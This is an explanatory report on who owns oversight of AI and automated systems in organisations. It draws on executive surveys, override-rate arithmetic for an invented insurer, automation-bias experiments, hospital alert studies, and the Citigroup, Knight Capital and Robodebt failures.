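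Board-level responsibility is also far removed from daily operations. A board might discuss AI risk four times a year, while someone may need to suspend a faulty route within hours. Only 37% of the executives said their governance was designed to scale with the use of agents. When the business wanted to deploy AI before governance was ready, 56% said their organisation went ahead within agreed risk limits and 33% said it delayed. Going ahead can be reasonable if someone monitors those limits and can enforce them.

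Suppliers add to the difficulty. Fifty-four percent of the executives acknowledged gaps or limitations in how their governance covered AI used by vendors and partners, and only 21% continuously monitored AI risk from third parties. An insurer that buys its triage software from a supplier could have a board member responsible for AI risk and still learn of a model update only when the override rate rises sharply.

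Earlier in the year, IBM (2026) surveyed 2,000 technology executives worldwide. Two-thirds of chief information officers and chief technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control, and 70% of the executives said teams across the business were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track it. The insurer's head of AI governance is in a similar position. However, few executives fully control everything they answer for, so some of the two-thirds will be describing ordinary delegation.

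On 15 September, the consulting and accountancy firm EY (2026) announced a survey of senior AI executives and reported that organisations were deploying AI and autonomous systems rapidly while their processes and controls failed to keep pace. That conclusion concerns whether controls are adequate, and controls can be inadequate even when they have a clear owner. Both EY and IBM sell AI governance services.

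### What people inside companies describe

Interviews with staff give a better idea of how a task ends up without an owner. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) held one-hour structured interviews for *Trust and Transparency in AI* with 15 professionals in Ireland and the United Kingdom. All worked at organisations that had built AI into their core business, in jobs ranging from cyber security and data analytics to marketing and customer support.

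Ten of the 15 interviewees described departments that worked in isolation and communicated poorly. Ten, including eight of the same people, described a need for clearer lines of responsibility. Compliance teams were often cut off from operations, which limited their ability to enforce oversight. Some interviewees said that departments did not want responsibility for AI compliance and thought another department should handle it, especially the documents. They saw this work as an administrative task that distracted people from their department's main goals.

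An insurer's claims department might refuse to own the override log because nobody rewards it for keeping one, even if the figures would look good. More information about the log would not change that. The head of claims would have to make the log part of somebody's job and allow time for it.

Three interviewees mentioned AI councils or steering committees that bring departments together, and all three also described a need for clearer lines of responsibility. A committee can bring the right people together without deciding which of them will read the override reports. These are only three people, and their committees may have been new, but their accounts fit Risk.net's finding that most banks had AI governance committees and fragmented ownership.

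Interviewees also disagreed about whether responsibility lay inside their company. Three saw the AI provider or product developer as accountable for the system. Non-technical staff tended to place accountability with outside providers or compliance departments, while technical staff talked more about the systems' risks and weaknesses. A business unit that leaves everything to the provider could miss its own duties as a deployer under the EU AI Act.

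McCormack and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks, and seven of the 15 interviewees worked for software-as-a-service companies. The interviews can therefore show how confusion arises, but not how common it is among hospitals or insurers. The interviewers were university researchers and had a less obvious commercial interest in the answers than most of the survey sponsors.

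### Why the figures differ

The percentages look inconsistent mainly because the sponsors asked different people about different things. The table leaves out the results and compares the questions.

| Study | Who answered | Subject of the main question on ownership or control | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk.net, *Operational Risk*, 2026 | 61 banks | Accountability for AI risk | News and data subscriptions |
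| Risk.net, *Model Risk*, 2026 | 44 banks | AI governance committees and checks on human review | News and data subscriptions |
| ORX, June 2026 | More than 30 financial institutions, plus discussions at 66 firms | Governance of generative AI | Membership and research |
| ProSight and Oliver Wyman, 2026 | More than 140 chief risk officers and equivalents | How developed AI governance is | Membership; consulting |
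| Wolters Kluwer, April 2026 | 230 US banking professionals | The least prepared part of incident response | Compliance software and services |
| IANS and Artico, reported by Hinton, 2026 | 514 security chiefs | The executive accountable for AI governance | Security advice; executive recruitment |
| IBM, June 2026 | 2,000 technology executives | Accountability for systems they do not fully control | AI technology and consulting |
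| EY, September 2026 | Senior AI executives | Whether controls keep pace with AI | Consulting and audit |
| IBM, September 2026 | 3,221 executives in Europe and the Middle East | Board responsibility for AI risk, and who answers for harm from agents | AI technology and consulting |
| McCormack and colleagues, 2025 | 15 professionals | Experience of making AI trustworthy | Nothing; university research |

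The invented insurer would do well in most of these surveys, even though nobody there has the duty to suspend the fraud route when the override rate reaches 19%. Its board has assigned AI risk to a director, so it would be among IBM's 98%. Its head of AI governance reports to an executive who is accountable for AI, so its security chief would not be among the 15% to 19%. It calculates the override rate every month, which a bank could count as formal monitoring of human review. An executive could answer every question honestly without discovering that nobody has the duty to suspend the route.

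A better question would name the control and ask about a recent event. For example, a researcher could ask who received the last override report that showed a breached threshold, what that person did, and when. If the respondent has to ask several colleagues, ownership may be unclear.

The researcher should also put the question to more than one team. If AI governance and the claims department each expect the other to act, each would report that the task has an owner. A survey with only one respondent per company cannot reveal this kind of gap, even if it covers thousands of companies.

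### Whether unclear ownership causes harm

None of these studies establishes that unclear ownership leads to more AI incidents. The nearest evidence is IBM's September survey of executives, but IBM did not report whether incidents were more common where ownership was unclear. In the survey, 80% of executives said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the past year. Only 40% of those organisations cited a change to their AI governance policy or framework in response. Market Business News' *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* notes that these figures come from executives' reports, not an independent audit. A company that left its policy alone may have retrained staff or changed the software instead.

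IBM, which sells technology for building controls into AI systems, reports in its June study that companies with such built-in controls had 25% fewer incidents than those that relied on manual governance. They also deployed 16 times as many agents and had operating margins 18% higher. But a company with more money and better engineers could have all of these advantages for reasons unrelated to its controls. The comparison is also about technical controls, which an organisation could build without deciding who is responsible for them.

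Comparing incident counts at companies with and without named owners could easily mislead. Suppose two insurers have the same fault in their triage systems. At one, a named owner reads the override reports, finds the fault and records an incident. At the other, nobody reads the reports, so the incident count stays at zero. The insurer with the clear owner would look worse in a survey. Researchers would need a measure of harm that does not depend on the company noticing it, such as the number of errors an outside team finds when it re-sorts a sample of claims at both insurers. They could then see whether naming an owner reduced the number of customers whose claims were sorted wrongly.

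## What override rates and periodic reviews can show

The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations, so it cannot show how many claims were sorted wrongly. One claims analyst can calculate it from the log, but it takes several teams to find out whether the overrides were right and which wrong recommendations the handlers accepted.

### Two teams with the same override rate

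Suppose two teams of claims handlers each receive 1,000 recommendations from the triage system, and 50 of each team's recommendations are wrong. Each team overrides 40.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Overrides that were right | 30 | 10 |
| Share of the 50 errors caught | 60% | 20% |
| Good recommendations rejected, out of 950 | 10 (about 1%) | 30 (about 3%) |
| Claims on the wrong route after review | 30 | 70 |

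The last row assumes that handlers choose the correct route when they override a wrong recommendation and a wrong route when they override a good one. With no reviewers, 50 claims would be misrouted. Team A reduces that to 30, but team B raises it to 70, so the insurer would do better to accept every recommendation than to rely on team B. Yet neither team would breach a threshold, because an override rate of 4% is within the insurer's band of 2% to 15%.

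The override rate combines three quantities:

override rate = (share of outputs that are wrong × share of errors caught) + (share of outputs that are right × share of good outputs rejected)

For team A this is 5% × 60% plus 95% × 1.05%, or 3% + 1%. For team B it is 1% + 3%. The log records only the total, so a change in the rate could come from the system, the handlers or both. If the supplier improved the system so that only 15 recommendations in 1,000 were wrong, team A, working just as carefully, would override about 19. Its rate would fall to 1.9% and breach the lower limit because the system had improved.

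To separate the three quantities, someone has to obtain outcome data, meaning evidence of which route each claim should have taken. Experienced claims staff can judge this from the files, but they should not be the handlers who made the original decisions. For suspected fraud, the answer may come months later from investigators in another department.

Someone also has to set the thresholds. Operational risk could require handlers to catch at least half of the errors and reject no more than 2% of good recommendations. To choose those numbers sensibly, it needs to know how much harm each mistake does, such as the money lost on a fraudulent claim or the effect of an investigation's delay on an honest customer. The claims department and the complaints team have that information.

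Finally, someone must be able to change the staffing or the system. If team B is rushed or badly trained, the head of claims can lower the daily target or retrain the handlers. If the system has become less accurate, the fix depends on the supplier and whoever manages its contract. An AI governance team that receives only the override rate cannot tell which of them to contact.

### What experiments find about reviewers

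Experiments on automation bias have found reviewers as weak as team B. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers simulated the product and made it wrong far more often than the invented triage system, so the percentages would not apply directly to a real workplace.

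Training reviewers to be sceptical does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. The 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group saw the original recommendations, while the other saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Mean diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the group with sound advice and 73.3% in the group with errors, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

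About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. Neither group worked without AI, so the trial measures the damage done by bad advice but cannot show whether these doctors would have done better with no AI advice.

The design of the screen can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports another trial, in which 72 trained doctors worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Some also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each case, calculated from the assessments of three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be quite small. An insurer that wanted similar ratings would need its supplier to change the handlers' screen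 and would have to assign an owner for the rating.

Other evidence suggests that automation bias is weaker in ordinary work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that matched their jobs. Many of the other nine used online workers who were paid by the task and had no stake in the answer. The survey suggests that a lack of incentive to review the advice properly may explain much of the effect. Claims handlers are experts doing their own jobs, but a demanding daily target may give them much the same incentives as the online workers.

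*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in working clinics that checked whether doctors were copying the AI's assessments. The researchers did little better than chance at telling which notes came from doctors who had the chatbot's help. This suggests the doctors were not simply copying, but the comparison had no planted errors, so it cannot show how many mistakes they would have caught.

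### Field studies with outside outcome data

The most useful field evidence comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial (N = 4,681) at a US agency where teams of about five social workers decide which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could consult an algorithm's score from 1 to 20, which predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. The teams kept full discretion and consulted the score in at least 73% of decisions.

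Children in the group with the algorithm had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the agency investigated the same proportion of families overall. Teams shifted their investigations towards children who were more likely to come to harm, but did not investigate more of the children with high scores. The teams' notes suggest that having the score let them think about recent changes in a family instead of searching for its history. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams and the algorithm together did better than the algorithm would have alone.

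An agency that measured only how often staff followed the score might have concluded that the tool had made little difference. Grimon and Mills found the benefit by linking the agency's files to statewide hospital records. The agency did not create those records, so repeating the measurement would require someone with the authority to obtain them and protect the children's privacy. The trial took place in one county, with teams that discussed each case, so a claims handler working alone may not get the same benefit.

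Results from courts are more mixed. Judges in one experiment followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions. In another study, some judges outperformed the algorithm. In sentencing, researchers found that age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from the advice. A single override rate for a court would hide both the skilled judges and any unfair pattern. Someone has to break the figures down by reviewer and by the characteristics of the people affected, and a lawyer or privacy officer may need to approve the use of personal data.

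### How hospitals judge overrides

Hospitals have the longest record of counting overrides. When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software may warn about an allergy, an interaction with another drug or the dose. The doctor overrides the alert by keeping the order. Many of these systems follow fixed rules rather than learning from data, but as with AI, reviewers still have to judge whether the person was right to disagree.

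*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of overrides that researchers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. In general, the researchers wrote criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines, published evidence and clinical experience. Pharmacists, doctors or nurses then checked the stated reason for each override against the criteria and the patient's chart. For example, a doctor who overrode a dose warning might have written "will monitor", which the criteria could accept where monitoring was a recognised precaution.

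Agreement between assessors was high in the studies that reported it, with kappa values from 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Only five of the 23 studies examined harm to patients, and according to Poly and colleagues, all five found more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides.

Two of the studies show that the override rate alone is a poor guide to whether overrides are appropriate. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers alerts about drugs that can be dangerous for patients with poor kidney function. Doctors overrode 78.2% of 4,120 alerts, and assessors considered only 85 of 289 sampled overrides (29.4%) appropriate. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug-interaction alerts in primary care, doctors overrode 60% of 24,849 alerts. The researchers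 then assessed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and judged 68.2% appropriate, so a manager who disciplined the most frequent overriders would often have punished sound decisions.

Most of this research examined only overrides, which is like checking the 40 claims that team A changed and ignoring the 960 it accepted. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined both. A doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse assessed 382 alerts from the emergency department of a hospital in Seoul, including 182 logged as accepted. They judged 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate, mainly because the doctors correctly ignored irrelevant alerts. Only 28 of the alerts were clinically relevant, and the doctors responded appropriately to 13 of those. The sample came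 from 20 frequently overridden alerts, so it does not represent the whole hospital.

The log was also wrong about many of the accepted alerts. Doctors often withdrew an order after a warning and then placed it again within 48 hours, which Park and colleagues counted as an override. On that definition, doctors overrode 355 of the 382 alerts, including at least 155 of the 182 logged as accepted. The insurer could have a similar problem if handlers accept a route and later change it on another screen. A claims analyst who sees only the triage log would miss those changes, so the analyst and the IT team have to agree on what counts as an override.

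The three assessors agreed much less than those in the earlier studies, with a kappa of 0.47 for the relevance of the alert and 0.28 for the doctor's response. Outcome data can therefore also depend on the assessor's judgement. An organisation needs written criteria and someone to settle disagreements, or two departments may report different catch rates from the same files.

Hospital data also give reason to doubt that a single override-rate threshold suits every department. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they process these drugs. Emergency staff overrode 3 of 75 alerts (4%), while rheumatology staff overrode 64 of 112 (57%). The two specialties may see different patients, so neither rate is necessarily a problem.

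Override rates also depend on how forcefully the software interrupts people. At a hospital studied in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, the system intercepted 96.91% of prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert, 54.2% of those with a warning and 0.99% of those with a reminder. Whoever chooses an alert's level therefore largely determines its override rate. Operational risk would misread the insurer's figures if the supplier turned a mandatory check into a reminder and told only the IT team.

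Too many false alarms can make overriding a habit, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns. People then miss the alerts that could prevent harm. The remedy is to improve or remove bad alerts, but the doctors who override them usually cannot do that themselves.

### What periodic reviews change

There is little evidence on periodic review. None of the studies of overrides tested whether a scheduled decision to renew a system leads anyone to restrict or end its use. The nearest evidence comes from a review of alerts at Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, described in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025).

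The team examined about 1,500 kinds of alert that interrupted staff between January and June 2023. Eleven of them produced nearly half of all overrides. Eight of the eleven had stable trends, and a panel of more than thirty doctors, nurses, pharmacists, managers and technical staff discussed why people kept overriding them. The panel attributed three to poor design and one to overlapping work by different staff. It linked the other four, which staff overrode 86% to 96% of the time, to regulatory or compliance requirements. A hospital may keep such an alert at every yearly review because it believes it has no choice. Repeating the review will change very little unless someone has the authority to check whether the rule requires an interruption.

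The remaining three alerts had risen sharply. One of them, which was unfamiliar to the panel, warned staff that a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection. Technical staff found no fault in its logic and no relevant software change. Clinical staff and managers pointed out that Mayo had ended universal masking at about the time of the increase, which was an important part of the explanation. Al Wahsh and colleagues note that the dashboards showed the rise but not its cause. An insurer's re-authorisation file would have the same weakness if the AI governance manager assembled it from system data without asking the claims department what had changed.

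Before the study, Mayo already expected people who proposed a new alert to report on its value within three months. Afterwards, the committee in charge of alerts added ongoing monitoring with dashboards. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended assigning ownership of the alerts they prioritised to the clinical practice, where people understand the work. The study is a good example of how a review can find problems, but it covers one organisation and has no comparison group, so it does not establish that the reviews reduced harm, or that reviewing on a fixed date works better than investigating whenever the override rate changes.

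Approvals are still worth revisiting, because both users' behaviour and the model can change. Judges in Kentucky changed their decisions when they received a risk tool and then drifted back towards their old habits, according to research cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A test in the first month would have overstated the tool's lasting effect. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), an experiment on AI for public services, repeated some tests about five months later without fixing the model version, so it could not separate the effects of different settings from change over time. A re-authorisation file that compares March with September needs the model version for both dates, which the supplier usually has to provide.

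User-access recertification, in which managers periodically confirm which staff should keep their access to a computer system, carries a similar risk of becoming routine approval. A manager can approve a list of 200 names in a minute, while removing someone who still needs access will bring an immediate complaint. An executive who renews AI permissions faces the same imbalance, because stopping a useful system causes trouble at once and renewing a faulty one may not.

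An organisation can measure whether this is happening to its own reviews. Suppose it renews 20 AI systems twice a year and all 40 decisions leave the permissions unchanged. As with a low override rate, this means either that the systems are fine or that nobody is checking them. Internal audit could compare each decision with the evidence in its file and count the renewals approved despite an error rate above the threshold. For access reviews, auditors could add a disabled account in the name of a fictitious former employee and see whether the manager removes it. Either test needs a manager outside the reviewing team who will act on a bad result.

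### Ways to test the reviewers

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, calls for direct evaluation of the timing, effectiveness and failure modes of human review. Few of the banks in Risk.net's study formally monitored these.

**Seeded cases**, the planted errors that Kasneci and Kasneci suggest, are the most direct test, and both ChatGPT trials used them. Team A should catch about 12 of 20 planted errors and team B about 4, so even a test this small would usually tell the teams apart. The insurer could run it every quarter.

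The planted errors have to resemble real ones. Experienced handlers are best placed to write them, but they must not warn their colleagues, and someone has to intercept every missed error before it affects a customer. This probably requires the claims department, AI governance and the IT team to work together, with internal audit checking the design. The test also does not show whether handlers would catch kinds of error that its designers did not think of. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends using known-wrong cases in training as well, which could give handlers practice with errors they rarely meet.

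**Review time** is easier to measure. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking how long reviewers spend, along with their rejection rates, reasons and training, and reviewing individual cases qualitatively. Review time is better evidence of an impossible workload than of good work. A handler who accepts 200 recommendations in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. If reading the file properly takes six minutes, a full day allows only 70. Training cannot fix that, and the head of claims can work it out before the system goes live. A long review time is harder to interpret, because the handler may have been reading carefully or may have left the file open during a break.

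**Sampling accepted outputs** is the only one of these methods that can find real errors the reviewers missed. Of the 960 recommendations each team accepted, team A missed 20 errors (2.1%) and team B missed 40 (4.2%). A random sample of 100 from each team would contain about two errors for team A and four for team B, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To compare the teams, the insurer would have to combine several months of samples, and somebody would have to pay for experienced staff to read the files.

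Reviewing cases that the AI did not flag can help substantially when the system misses problems. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of payments under SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target by reviewing the flagged cases alone. The number rose to 25 when they also used ordinary review, which can find errors in unflagged cases. Real reviewers might do better or worse than in the simulation. *Beyond accuracy* similarly argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, as well as on the reviewers' competence. The insurer's supplier or IT team may control that selection without thinking of it as part of oversight.

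The people who check the sample also make mistakes. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), a mathematical model of organisations that combine people and AI agents, includes a rule under which a person decides a random 25% of the cases on which all the agents agreed. In the model, replacing the original decision helps only if this person is wrong less often than the decisions already accepted. Applied to team A, the rule would send a checker 240 accepted claims, of which about five would be wrong. If the checker were wrong 3% of the time and their decision always replaced the handler's, about seven would be wrong after the review, which would be slightly worse. Having the checker and the handler discuss each disagreement, or a third person decide it, would be safer.

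### When the override rate becomes a target

The override rate becomes a worse measure of people's work once managers judge them by it. Speed targets already push the rate down, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding should not harm the careers of staff who work to such targets. Some managers might respond by setting a minimum override rate, but staff could easily meet it with poorly judged overrides.

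Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers cues until there is enough evidence to intervene. In signal detection theory, the ability to tell bad outputs from good ones is separate from the readiness to intervene, and a minimum override rate affects only the readiness. Under the theory's standard model, if team B overrode enough recommendations to match team A's 60% catch rate without getting better at telling bad from good, it would also reject about 22% of the good recommendations. For every 1,000 recommendations, it would make roughly 210 unnecessary changes to catch 20 more errors.

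This objection is serious when the rate is used in bonuses or appraisals, but weaker when it is only monitored. A sudden change is easy to spot and is still a reason to review some files. Operational risk could set the limits for the whole department, and the head of claims could judge individual handlers on seeded cases and a fair sample of their decisions.

Even then, the department has an incentive to stay inside the limits. When the insurer's rate fell to 1.4%, six careless overrides per 1,000 recommendations would have brought it back to 2%. The report would no longer have shown a breach, although the handlers were still accepting claims they had not read.

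## What failures of oversight controls reveal about ownership

Override figures rarely show what happened after a warning appeared. Official investigations can, because investigators can demand logs, internal reports and testimony. They have examined three failures in particular detail: a trading error at Citigroup in 2022, a trading loss at Knight Capital in 2012, and Australia's Robodebt welfare scheme. All three involved automated systems rather than modern AI, but each organisation still had to decide who would read the warnings and who could stop the system.

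A missing owner contributed to the harm if the organisation had a warning in time, nobody had been made responsible for responding, and a response would have reduced the harm. If a responsible person received the warning and did nothing, the control had an owner and the harm had another cause.

### Citigroup's trading error

On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London-based broker meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader entered 58 million as the number of units instead of the dollar value, which created a basket worth $444 billion. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates conduct in UK financial markets, the field the trader used to check the total relied on a price feed that was down. The field therefore showed minus 58 million, close to what the trader expected.

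A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of these were hard blocks, which traders cannot override, and the other 646 were soft blocks, which they can. The trader overrode all the soft blocks with one click. The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the basket. A second pop-up showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

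| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:48 | The Algorithmic Service Desk, which monitors orders from Citigroup's own traders, hands over to the Electronic Execution desk because of planned leave |
| 08:56 | The trader overrides the soft warnings and confirms the order; 284 alerts about large orders appear on the monitoring screen within seconds |
| 09:07 | The trader notices an unexpected position in a separate risk system |
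| 09:10 | The trader cancels the order after several attempts |
| 09:31 | A third team, E-Trading Risk and Controls, emails the Electronic Execution desk about the incident |
| About four hours later | The third team follows up, having received no reply |

Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time of the cancellation. A European share index had fallen just over 4%, and the firm lost $48 million.

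The Electronic Execution desk was monitoring that morning under a scheduled handover, and staff generally understood that it covered for the other team. But the desk usually watched clients' orders and did not ordinarily monitor suspended orders from Citigroup's own traders. When the market fell, its staff answered clients' questions, telephoned other trading desks and checked the news for a cause. They did not connect the fall with the alerts on their screen. The desk they were covering had been one person short for a year, although the FCA accepts that Citigroup had tried to fill the post. The third team's system had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. More training, more staff and a better filter would have helped, but naming an owner would not have.

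One of the thresholds provides better evidence of an ownership gap. Citigroup's trading system suspended a stock order if the price moved too far after the order arrived. The Electronic Execution desk raised this limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the error in May 2022. The PRA concluded that a 5% limit would have significantly reduced the amount sold.

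Citigroup had an annual review in which the owner of each mandatory trading threshold had to justify it and a second-line team challenged the justification. An outside review found that evidence of these challenges was sometimes missing, and that the inventory omitted some controls in the traders' order system. The regulators do not say whether the annual review covered the 15% emergency limit, so the limit may have had no owner, or an owner who neglected it. An end date would have covered both possibilities, because the limit would have returned to 5% unless someone renewed it.

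In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors also warned that managers of the cash equities business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa did not monitor traders' overrides of soft blocks. The finding covered the order system involved in the 2022 error, though the trader worked on a different desk. A compliance team reported the same weakness in October 2020.

A monthly report could not have stopped an order that was live for 14 minutes, but it might have prompted someone to redesign the pop-up. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader explained that such pop-ups appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. Traders can get into the habit of dismissing such warnings, as doctors do with hospital alerts. The FCA later faulted Citigroup for failing to review a pop-up that traders could override without reading.

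Two other findings in the PRA's notice concern handovers between teams. The August 2020 audit found that the technology team had not made a requested change to a limit after six months. Between January 2020 and February 2021, equity derivatives traders changed another limit about 985 times without the approval of the council responsible for it. The council had the authority, but the traders did not know that they needed its approval, so its role had no effect.

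Citigroup's immediate fixes were mostly automatic limits. Within two weeks it added a hard block on any basket above $4 billion, cut the limit on a single order from $2 billion to $250 million, and returned the price limit to 5%. The FCA found that the basket limit would have prevented the incident entirely. The firm's New York desk had used such a limit since May 2013, but Citigroup had not extended it to the European version of the system.

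The PRA also required an independent review, which criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately and never following a trade through all of them. The PRA fined the firm £33.9 million and the FCA fined it £27.8 million.

### Knight Capital's unread emails

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. In late July 2012, it installed new code on seven of the eight servers of its order router, the software that splits customers' orders and sends them to exchanges. A technician missed the eighth server, which still held the code for "Power Peg", a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, described what followed in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

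On 1 August, between about 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of Knight's staff. The emails referred to the router and contained the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

The eighth server then began repeating orders, because in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted completed trades without retesting the old code. The server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

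Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but their monitoring tool did not display the limit, send an alert or stop further orders. Knight also had no procedure for responding to a serious incident, so its technology staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well and made the losses grow faster.

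Knight meets the three conditions better than Citigroup. Its staff had the emails for up to 89 minutes before the market opened, but nobody was assigned to respond to them. The SEC concluded that including these messages in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the loss. It also found that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Two of the six tasks, receiving reports and acting on them, therefore had no effective owner.

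Naming a recipient for the email might not have been enough. The recipient would have had to recognise a function that Knight had abandoned nine years earlier and realise that it was still on a live server. Someone without that knowledge could have forwarded the email to another team and waited for an answer. The owner would have needed to understand the router or be able to keep it disconnected until a colleague explained the message.

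Knight's periodic review had the opposite problem, with many people assigned to it. A supervisory control group carried out the reviews, a senior member of each business unit approved them, and a compliance analyst checked the work twice a year. Eight senior employees signed statements for the chief executive, who signed the firm's annual certification in March 2012.

But staff disagreed about whether some of the procedures required them to evaluate a control or only to confirm that it existed. The reviews never covered what would happen if the router malfunctioned, which shows that an organisation can assign a person to every stage of a review and still have nobody ask the important question. The final certificate was also defective, because it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule when it should have certified that the controls and procedures complied. The SEC accepted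 that this was an unintentional drafting error that the chief executive had not noticed.

Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. It agreed to hire an independent consultant to review how it installed code, set financial limits and responded to incidents. Knight then had to propose a date for adopting the consultant's recommendations and get the SEC's staff to approve that date.

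### Robodebt and the divided departments

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It relied heavily on income averaging, which spreads a person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$13,000 in six months of work, then had no income and claimed benefits for the other six. Averaging makes it appear that they earned A$500 every fortnight, including when they correctly reported earning nothing, and so creates a false debt.

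Before Robodebt, a mismatch with tax records was a reason for a compliance officer at the Department of Human Services (DHS) to check the file. According to barnoldlaw (2023), a law blog, officers manually reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. Robodebt replaced this process with automated rules that, according to the inquiry, had "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action" (quoted in iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). Figures in the Australian Government response to the inquiry add up to about 1.15 million reviews across the scheme's three main phases.

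DHS paid benefits, and the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for policy. In June 2014, DHS set out the scheme without identifying any legal obstacle and decided to develop it alone. DSS obtained its own legal advice, and in November 2014 its lawyers told it that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation". LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, reports that the inquiry found no evidence that the advice reached DHS at the time. The Minister for Social Services put the scheme forward in the 2015 budget.

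Separate lists can produce this kind of ownership gap. DSS had a legal opinion on a scheme that DHS was building. Each department could regard its own part as finished, even though neither made sure that the scheme's designers had read the advice.

The gap explains much less about the later years. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial supervisor, APRA, the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely on the basis of averaging. By then ministers and senior officials had known of the criticism for almost three years, and they had the authority to act. Better reporting of warnings would not have helped if the people receiving them did not want to stop.

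The inquiry was a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry. Many of the recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) concern who must tell whom:

- The agreement between the two agencies should require them to consult on and disclose legal advice where their work overlaps.
- Lawyers should finalise draft advice within three months, or the agency should document a decision not to finalise it.
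- Both agencies should have a system for bringing significant tribunal decisions to the attention of senior officials.
- Managers should have a process for reviewing and answering feedback from frontline staff.

The rule on draft advice is close to a re-authorisation, since it sets a deadline and permits only two outcomes. The rule on tribunal decisions resembles override monitoring, because a tribunal that sets aside a debt overrides the department's decision, and a series of such rulings can reveal a fault in the method.

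The Royal Commission recommended that the agency remove any feature that lets the marker identifying a welfare recipient as vulnerable expire automatically. Automatic expiry is a useful safeguard for permissions, but it leaves people exposed when it ends a protection that everyone has forgotten about. An insurer that sets its triage system to stop on 30 September should check that the same date does not also end any extra checks for vulnerable customers.

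The government accepted all 56 recommendations fully or in principle. But on automated decisions, it committed only to considering a legal framework and an audit body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. An opinion article in The New Daily argued in April 2026 that nothing had changed on either proposal.

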